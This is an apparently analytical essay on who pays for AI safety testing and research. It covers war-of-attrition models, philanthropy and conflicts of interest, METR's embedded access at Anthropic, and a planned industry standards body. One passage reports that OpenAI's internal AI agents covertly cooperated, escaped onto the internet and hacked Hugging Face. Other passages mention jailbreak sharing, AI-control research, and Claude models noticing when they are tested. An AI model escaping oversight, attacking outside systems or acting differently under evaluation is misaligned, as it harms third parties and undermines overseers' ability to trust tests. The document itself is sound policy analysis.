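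The companies kept cooperating after the deal failed. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption from antitrust law. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* relays the remarks from Bloomberg. His remarks make it less likely that the deal failed because of antitrust law.

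Google DeepMind has tried a technical solution to the problem of secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company let two outside organisations test a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure computing environment. The environment prevented the outsiders from copying the model and Google from reading their encrypted questions. If rivals could use the same method, testing would reveal less about how a model works. It wouldn't help with liability, because the tests would still be meant to find the model's faults.

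### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, runs a wider exchange. In March 2025 all its member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are flaws in their models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a developer's systems; and signs that models are gaining dangerous abilities, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

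Sharing a jailbreak takes little extra work once a company has found it. The main drawback is the risk of revealing a weakness to competitors. A warning is also most useful when it is fresh, so a company gains little by waiting for another to speak first. The agreement still came 20 months after the Forum's launch, even though information sharing was part of its purpose from the beginning. The Forum had spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers, deciding what they could share and setting up legal protections, so the delay looks administrative rather than strategic.

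Only members get the information, so it is a club good. Members therefore have a reason to contribute if the others would notice and exclude a company that only listened. However, the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish how much each company shares. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that these had helped them make their models safer. It gave no numbers and no examples of an attack that a warning had stopped, and its description would also fit a group in which one company shared a lot and several shared nothing.

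The Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That would protect more users but weaken the incentive to join. In May the Forum published an issue brief, listed in its *FMF Information Sharing*, on how information sharing differs from incident reporting and incident response. The Forum argues that confusing the three could produce a system that does none of them well.

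Some of the members' work has since become public. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all endorsed version 1.0, and outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026. Anyone can use the method for free, but it is much more useful to each company if the others use it too. A company that wants a common standard has to help write it or accept what its rivals write.

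### Is most safety research a by-product?

These cases suggest a broader objection to the war-of-attrition explanation. Perhaps developers do most safety research because they need it to sell their models, and others benefit from what they publish. A customer doesn't much care whether a model can't answer a reasonable question or won't, so teaching a model when to refuse is product development. Customers also dislike flattery and made-up facts. OpenAI noticed a similar overlap in the joint exercise, where its reasoning models tended to do best on safety, since training models to reason also makes them more capable.

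If this is right, p is larger than c for most safety research, and no war of attrition arises. A developer may even hurry, since the first company to solve a problem has a better product for a while. Publishing afterwards takes little extra effort, and it attracts researchers and makes an accident at another company less likely. The objection explains Petri well, and also why OpenAI and Anthropic could exchange tests so easily in 2025, since both already had them.

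But this argument covers only research that helps the product soon. OpenAI could point to improvements in GPT-5 on flattery, made-up facts and misuse, all of which directly affect customers or the company's reputation. It wrote mainly that it was tracking deception and power-seeking and planned to publish more research. This is weak evidence of neglect, because those problems are also harder, but it is what one would expect if product needs set the priorities.

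The wait is much longer for research whose benefits come late. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to each of two developers, but only ten years after one of them pays for it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that benefit is worth about $110 million at the time of payment. The net gain is then only about $10 million, and the mean wait before either developer pays would be nearly 50 years. Companies that expect their models to be obsolete within two years may discount such work even more heavily.

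Upkeep has the same problem on a smaller scale. Arcadia wrote that the people who first created tests had too little incentive to do the slow work of checking and maintaining them. New tools get attention, but hardly anyone notices a repair. Inspect Evals was short of staff even though government testers relied on it.

Some research also makes its sponsor look bad. If the provider would lose $50 million in sales by publishing a test, the mean wait in the basic example would double to five years. Developers do publish some unwelcome results. In its January comparison, for instance, Anthropic reported that recent Claude models remarked much more often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they were being tested, which makes Claude's good behaviour in tests less reassuring. But Anthropic disclosed this in an announcement where Claude shared first place, and it is hard to know what a company has decided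 not to publish.

A developer gains if customers hear about a competitor's faults. OpenAI, for example, had no commercial reason to hide how often Claude refused to answer. Competitors could therefore pay for much of the unflattering research that a developer would not fund on its own models. But they can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the deal that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned would not have included unreleased models.

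## Outside evaluators and the philanthropies that pay them

A free test suite works equally well whoever paid for it, but an independent test loses some of its value if the tested company pays, because people then have less reason to believe a good result. OpenAI, for example, has the money to pay for a test of its own models and would gain from passing, but paying would make the pass less convincing. Philanthropists pay for much of this work instead, so developers may be waiting for them, as well as for each other, to pay.

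### Why it matters who pays for a test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the problems and had access to most of them. Epoch said a contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but the score became harder to trust.

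*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay.

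This affects how long a developer will wait. Suppose a test costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to a developer if an independent funder pays for it, but only half as much if the developer pays. Paying for the test itself would bring the developer a net gain of $50 million, and at a 10 percent discount rate a year's delay costs it $5 million. If an independent funder pays, the developer gains $300 million, which is $250 million more. It therefore prefers to wait whenever an independent funder has more than a 2 percent chance per year of paying. In general, this indifference rate is

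h = r(sv − c)/(v − sv + c)

where s is the share of the test's value that survives if the developer pays. When s is 1, as for a test suite, this is the earlier formula and the rate is 0.2 a year. When s is below a third, the developer would never pay. It looks like a free rider, but its staying out of the funding is part of what makes the test worth having.

### Which money the evaluators take

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference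 organisation TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's share at about $17 million.

METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier forum post, its founder Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes hiring harder, since Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment, especially because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR's *Why donate?* describes having a wide range of independent donors as its way of keeping evaluations trustworthy.

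Apollo Research is less strict about taking developers' money. Open Philanthropy gave it a start-up grant in 2023, and it later accepted money from the AI Safety Fund, which four developers helped finance. Because the fund pools contributions, Apollo doesn't have to please any one company to get paid. Developers still have more potential influence over its results than they would if only philanthropists had contributed.

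Redwood Research, another non-profit, works mainly on AI control, ways to prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to. It depends heavily on one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

All of these groups need developers' cooperation, which donors can't buy, so even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money can depend on its goodwill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. Developers also contribute staff time and internal data. METR has red-teamed the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, which no outsider could do without the companies' help.

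### What Anthropic showed METR and what it withheld

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team almost the same access as its own employees. The six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

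METR had already begun a large assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. According to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data included the computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

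METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

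The public still learned something from the access. In August, Anthropic had said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

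Deeper access seems to have led to more secrecy about the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in an October review of another part of the August report, or to block its publication, but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But that review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The October terms give Anthropic no veto over METR's publishing its risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). An evaluator with deeper access sees more that the company wants removed, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of the company's cooperation.

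The redactions also make the assessment less useful to other developers, who get METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason is at least partly safety, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could speed up everyone. The secrecy also benefits a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

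At $500,000 a year per person, METR's two and a half people for eleven weeks cost about $260,000, which hardly seems worth a war of attrition. The scarce part was access, which only Anthropic could grant. OpenAI could have paid METR's whole budget, but it could not have let METR into Anthropic's offices, so Anthropic could not leave this to a rival. A company might still hesitate to admit evaluators before its competitors do, because it would face criticism that they avoid. Anthropic called on every frontier developer to admit evaluators, but committed to doing so without waiting for the others.

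*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the company, and powerless because Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Refusing money does not remove these ties, and the field is small. Ajeya Cotra, for example, used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR.

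These objections make METR a weak substitute for a regulator, but they don't show that its findings were wrong. METR published a less reassuring interpretation of the early warning threshold than Anthropic's own. However, investors may have liked hearing that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. We therefore can't tell from the assessment whether METR would publish a finding that threatened Anthropic's business, or whether Anthropic would continue to give METR access afterwards.

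Alternatively, the developer can pay and admit that this is a problem. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For Anthropic that is at least $200 million a year on average, nearly twelve times METR's whole Audacious Project grant. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from governments, but will fund the work directly because neither source exists yet.

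Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect. But Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in 2025 and could survive losing this contract, whereas a small non-profit that depended on $200 million a year from Anthropic could not.

### Philanthropy after the Hugging Face breach

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood. METR also published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

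Redwood could respond because a philanthropist had already paid for its staff. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is about as much as the combined funding from all the Alignment Project's backers. A fund set up after the breach would have had to find researchers first, as the oil companies had to find engineers after Macondo. OpenAI got experienced investigators at short notice, though it had not paid to keep them available.

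Coefficient Giving has made an even larger commitment to the alignment institute Resolution. Resolution announced a grant of $160 million, with $108 million unconditional and $52 million conditional. The unconditional part alone is more than ten times what the founders of the AI Safety Fund first announced. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, and Epoch's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from it since March 2025. Epoch therefore has much less need for a contract like the one behind FrontierMath.

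The OpenAI Foundation could outspend Coefficient Giving. One percent of the foundation's assets is about $1.7 billion, roughly ten times the grant to Resolution. Its known safety grants, such as the $4.9 million of Superalignment grants in 2024, are far smaller. Taking its money could also make an evaluator less independent of OpenAI, since nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the company restructured in October 2025.

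### How a slow philanthropist can lengthen the wait

These grants are large enough to crowd out developers' own spending. Even the expectation of a grant can reduce that spending, because in a war of attrition developers wait longer to fund research themselves if they think a philanthropist will pay.

In the basic example, each of two developers is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that somebody else pays is 0.2 a year. If a philanthropist pays at a rate of 0.1 a year, the rival has to supply only the other 0.1 to keep a developer indifferent, so each developer cuts its rate by 0.1. Together they take away 0.2 while the philanthropist adds 0.1, so the suite arrives later than it would have without the philanthropist.

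| Philanthropist's rate (per year) | Rate of each developer | Combined rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 year |

At a rate of 0.2, the philanthropist pays for everything and the suite takes twice as long to arrive. The rate must reach at least 0.4 for the delay to be no longer than it was originally. With five developers, the mean delay increases less, from four years to five at worst. The developers gain nothing until the philanthropist's rate exceeds 0.2, because up to that point the later arrival exactly offsets the money they save.

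A known payment date has a similar effect. If a philanthropist will certainly pay in T years, waiting is worth $300 million × e^(−0.1T) to a developer, compared with $200 million from paying now. Waiting is better if T is less than about four years. So if everyone knows that a foundation will pay for the suite in year ten, neither developer will pay after about year six. If neither has paid by then, the suite won't arrive before year ten.

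The philanthropist could avoid this by refusing to pay, but a foundation that cares about safety would struggle to keep refusing when a useful project was about to fail. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma. The foundation could more credibly pay immediately, which at least removes the delay, or offer money only if developers match it. Resolution's conditional $52 million could encourage other contributions if the condition is that others pay too, but not if the money depends on the institute's own progress.

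This argument relies on the symmetric equilibrium, so it shares that equilibrium's weaknesses. It also applies much better to test suites and alignment research than to independent testing, where a developer's money is a poor replacement for a philanthropist's. METR, for example, would refuse gifts from Anthropic, so its donors can't crowd them out.

### What studies of charitable giving find

Most studies of crowding out measure how private donations change when a government gives more. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents in laboratory experiments but raised them by 6 cents outside the laboratory.

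One likely reason is that people in experiments know what everyone else is giving, while most donors to real charities have little idea what the government pays. Developers may be more like the people in experiments in this respect, since there are few of them and the largest grants are public. But developers also care about their reputations, which many experiments deliberately leave out.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants displaced about 75 cents of private donations, almost entirely because charities did less fundraising after receiving a grant. If the same applies here, an institute with $108 million guaranteed may not ask Google or Meta for money. OpenSSL's users paid when somebody called them, so fewer requests could matter more than any strategic waiting by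 developers.

A large first gift can also attract others. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) describes a campaign to raise money for computers at the University of Central Florida. Contributions were nearly six times as high when people were told that donors had already covered 67 percent of the cost instead of 10 percent. People may take early money as a sign that a project is good, or that it will happen. OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project after others had paid and experts had reviewed the proposals, which fits this pattern better than it fits crowding out.

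None of these studies is about foundations and competing companies. The test would be to compare what developers did after large philanthropic grants in fields they had been funding themselves, but so far there are too few such cases.

### Money that depends on AI companies' value

Much of the new money in philanthropy will come from people who own shares in the companies that need testing. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers philanthropy of every kind and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, enough for four $100 million test suites. Such forecasts give developers some reason to let philanthropists pay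 for testing.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI has come to depend on how highly investors value AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if frontier developers lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter relayed a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model, Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major safety funders such as Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Chen notes that Anthropic has since gone public, so half of Berger's condition now seems to hold.

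Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. This seems right if the crash happened only because investors had been too optimistic. It is less convincing if the crash followed a serious accident, because everybody would want independent investigators just when the investigators' donors had lost most of their money.

The existing evaluators could probably survive a crash in the value of Anthropic's shares, but the planned expansion could not. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, holds more than $7.7 billion of those shares. If that is true, an 80 percent fall in their value would leave about $1.5 billion, more than 40 times Redwood's grant.

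Bass also claims that METR depends on this money and is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so some of their money could still reach METR indirectly. The argument applies more directly to Redwood, Resolution and Epoch, which all have large grants from Coefficient Giving. Some of METR's named donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mostly distributes money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round.

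Some of the developers' shareholders end up paying by choice. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. When Moskovitz sells Anthropic shares to fund Redwood, though, Anthropic's accounts don't change and its other shareholders pay nothing. The matching of employees' donations does come out of the company's own funds, so every shareholder bears part of the cost.

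These donors probably give because they care about the world beyond their investments, rather than to protect those investments. If a $100 million suite is worth $300 million to each of five developers, a shareholder would need nearly 7 percent of all five to recover the cost, and most owners hold much less. Shareholders who became rich from Anthropic are paying for research that Google, Meta and xAI can use, while those companies' shareholders contribute little in this way.

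Shareholder money creates a weaker conflict of interest than a direct fee, but still a conflict. If Bass's figure is right, a report that cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost Good Ventures $77 million, about twice the grant that pays for Redwood. Bass thinks the bias is towards exaggerating AI's dangers, because fear creates demand for evaluators and makes the models seem powerful. It is just as plausible that such a funder would prefer reassuring reports. The financial tie alone doesn't show which is right, and it would be more useful to know whether funders see reports before publication or can cut a grant after one they dislike.

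METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees deals with the most obvious version of this problem. Anthropic's listing made many people who worry about AI much richer, but under the ban METR can't take their money while they work at Anthropic. An employee who gave to a pooled fund and let its managers choose the projects might still end up funding METR.

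## A standards body funded by the industry

An evaluator can take developers' money more safely if every developer has to pay and none can choose who tests it. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI models, with funding that would "likely mostly come from industry".

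The body would need a lot of money to hire first-rate technical staff and run large-scale tests. It would choose the benchmarks used to determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit those models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the US. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted frontier developers to give safety and security research "sufficient" resources, but didn't say how much would be sufficient.

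### From an essay to a planned authority

The proposal was popular at first. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator in that plan would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets, but it was unclear who would pay for the regulator.

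The White House then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken to President Trump about the idea that month. The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) reports that a senior official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator, while another person said he only wanted its appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration.

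Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

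SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department already does some testing, but 李 reports that some planners doubted whether the department had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* (2026).

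The planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, but they had not yet approached everyone on their list. They had not decided who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. No budget or fee was public by late September.

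Meta's opposition doesn't look like free riding, because a free rider would want the standards body to exist and its rivals to pay for it. In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that holding a model back for as little as four weeks would make the US considerably more likely to lose its lead to China, The Next Web reports. If that is his real view, he thinks compulsory testing does more harm than good, and Meta would oppose it even if it were free.

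Zuckerberg supported the White House accord of 29 September and reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord gives each company its own duties, such as hiring an outside auditor, so a company can honour it without paying towards shared tests.

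### How FINRA charges its members

Hassabis and the planners of SAFA both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it. Each year it charges every firm a percentage of its gross revenue, with rates that vary by revenue band and a small minimum payment. It also charges for each registered employee and for securities trades, and collects smaller fees for things like registration and exams. Together these bring in more than $1 billion a year.

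A brokerage firm can't avoid these fees by refusing to join FINRA, because American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. FINRA can suspend a member that doesn't pay. The law also requires FINRA to divide its charges fairly among members and to file fee changes with the SEC.

SAFA would have none of this legal backing. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate regulation to an industry body. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an AI body could charge a developer that didn't want to join.

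A voluntary fee can become hard to avoid even if no law requires it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, preferred a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film-rating system. Studios can choose whether to pay for a rating, but many cinemas won't show unrated films. If banks and hospitals refused to buy models that SAFA hadn't approved, developers would have a similar reason to pay, because they would get access to customers, which is a private return.

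The Frontier Model Forum already runs on fees from its members, whose representatives sit on its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. This shows that developers will pay for an organisation they control, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay for one that could fail their models.

### What a compulsory fee changes

A compulsory fee removes a developer's financial reason to wait for others to pay. If a developer owes $20 million whatever it does, waiting saves it nothing and only delays the benefits.

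In the earlier example, a $100 million suite is worth $300 million to each of five identical developers. In the war of attrition, each can expect to gain $200 million, or $1 billion for the group. If a law makes each pay $20 million immediately, each gains $280 million and the group gains $1.4 billion, so the fee recovers everything the developers would have lost to delay.

Frontier developers differ widely, so an equal fee may seem unfair. Suppose a standards body has a $100 million budget and three hypothetical members. One is a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion, of which $25 billion comes from AI. The other two are AI companies with revenue of $60 billion and $40 billion. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

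| Basis of the fee | Conglomerate | Larger AI company | Smaller AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Revenue from AI | 20 | 48 | 32 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A fee on all revenue would be 0.02 percent, and a fee on AI revenue would be 0.08 percent. If the law imposed any of the three formulas, companies would stop waiting for one another to pay, since none could lower its own bill by holding out.

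The budget also has to be the right size. In the earlier model of a grant pool, developers X, Y and Z benefit from research in the ratio 10 to 6 to 4, and the best pool is $20 million. If each has to pay a third of the total, X wants a pool of $30 million, Y wants $18 million and Z wants $12 million. If they pay in proportion to their benefit, all three want $20 million. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed this way of sharing the cost of public goods in 1919, but it gives each developer a reason to understate its benefit. Basing payments on revenue would be much easier to check, but revenue may be a poor guide to how much a company gains from safety research.

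### Waiting over the shares

Somebody still has to choose the fee formula. Counting only AI revenue, rather than all revenue, would shift $60 million in fees from the conglomerate to the two AI companies. If the body can't start until they all agree, each side may hold out for the formula it prefers.

Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen analysed this kind of delay in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), asking why countries let deficits and inflation continue for years although everybody agrees that taxes must rise. In their model, two groups want the reform, but whichever gives in first pays more than half of the new taxes. Both suffer until then, and neither knows how badly the other is suffering. The group that suffers more gives in sooner. One of their examples is France after the First World War, where the left wanted to tax wealth and the right wanted to tax consumption. The deadlock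 lasted until 1926, when Raymond Poincaré's government stabilised the currency, largely on the right's terms.

Alesina and Drazen found that the reform happens immediately if the two groups share its cost equally, because neither then gains by holding out. The more unequal the shares, the longer the expected delay. Anything that makes waiting more painful for both groups, such as higher inflation, brings the reform forward.

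The earlier equation gives a simple version of their result for two identical developers who know each other's payoffs. Let α be the share of the cost that falls on the developer that gives in. A year's delay costs that developer r(v − αc), and it would save (2α − 1)c if the other gave in instead. The indifference rate is therefore

h = r(v − αc)/((2α − 1)c)

The table uses the same numbers as before: v = $300 million, c = $100 million and r = 10 percent.

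| Shares of the cost | Indifference rate (per year) | Mean delay | Each developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | No reason to wait | None | $250m |
| 60/40 | 1.2 | 5 months | $240m |
| 70/30 | 0.58 | 10 months | $230m |
| 90/10 | 0.26 | 23 months | $210m |
| 100/0 | 0.2 | 30 months | $200m |

The last row is the basic war of attrition. Agreeing to share the cost removes most of the delay, as long as the shares aren't too unequal. This may be why organisers so often ask everyone for the same amount, as the Linux Foundation did after Heartbleed and the oil companies did with their containment system. Equal shares take little account of who benefits most, but they avoid a dispute over how to divide the cost.

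Of the three invented companies, the one with the most money at stake in the formula is the most willing to wait. Suppose the body is worth $300 million to each of them. A month's delay costs the conglomerate about $1.8 million, and winning the argument could save it $60 million, so it should hold out if the AI companies have more than a 3 percent chance of giving in that month. The smaller AI company loses about $2.2 million a month and could save only $24 million, so it needs a 9 percent chance.

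I doubt that real developers would fight for long over sums like these, though.

 

The $60 million is about 80 minutes of the conglomerate's revenue. The rules could cost a company much more than the fee. If a 30-day review postponed a model that would earn $1 billion a month, the developer could lose up to ten times the body's whole budget, although some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost. Developers will therefore probably bargain hardest over which models have to wait and for how long. Alesina and Drazen's model applies to this bargaining too, because a developer concedes by accepting a threshold that covers its own models but not a rival's.

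The model assumes that the parties can't compromise. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) that two bargainers who take turns making offers, and who know each other's payoffs, reach a compromise immediately. Political parties may have promised their voters never to accept a particular tax, but companies can write any split they like into a contract. A long dispute over SAFA's fees would therefore suggest that the developers had misjudged how much their rivals wanted SAFA, or that they actually disagreed about something other than the fees.

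### Pledges that bind only if others sign

Without a law, the nearest substitute for a compulsory fee is a conditional pledge, which a developer has to honour only if enough others make the same pledge. Suppose the $100 million body is worth $60 million to each of five developers, so none would pay for it alone. Each pledges $20 million on condition that all five sign. A developer that refuses stops the project and gives up a gain of $40 million, so it does better to sign.

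This works badly if one of the five is a stubborn type, because its refusal stops the other four from going ahead. The organisers could require only four signatures, with each signatory paying $25 million. But then the developer that stays out gets $60 million of benefits for free, while each of the others gains $35 million after paying its share. Once three have signed, the last two are in a war of attrition over which will be the fourth. At a 10 percent discount rate, that war lasts more than three and a half years on average.

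Another weakness of requiring all five signatures is that nobody may believe the requirement will be enforced. If one developer refuses, the other four would still gain by splitting the bill, and even two splitting it would gain $10 million each. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson made a similar point in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). If a small group is enough to make a project worthwhile, each potential member has a reason to stay out and leave it to the others, even if those who join can bargain without difficulty. The requirement is more believable if the offer expires on a fixed date and the organisers can't easily make another.

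A hold-out that the others need can demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after developed countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of the developed world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the US withdrew in 2001, the treaty couldn't reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

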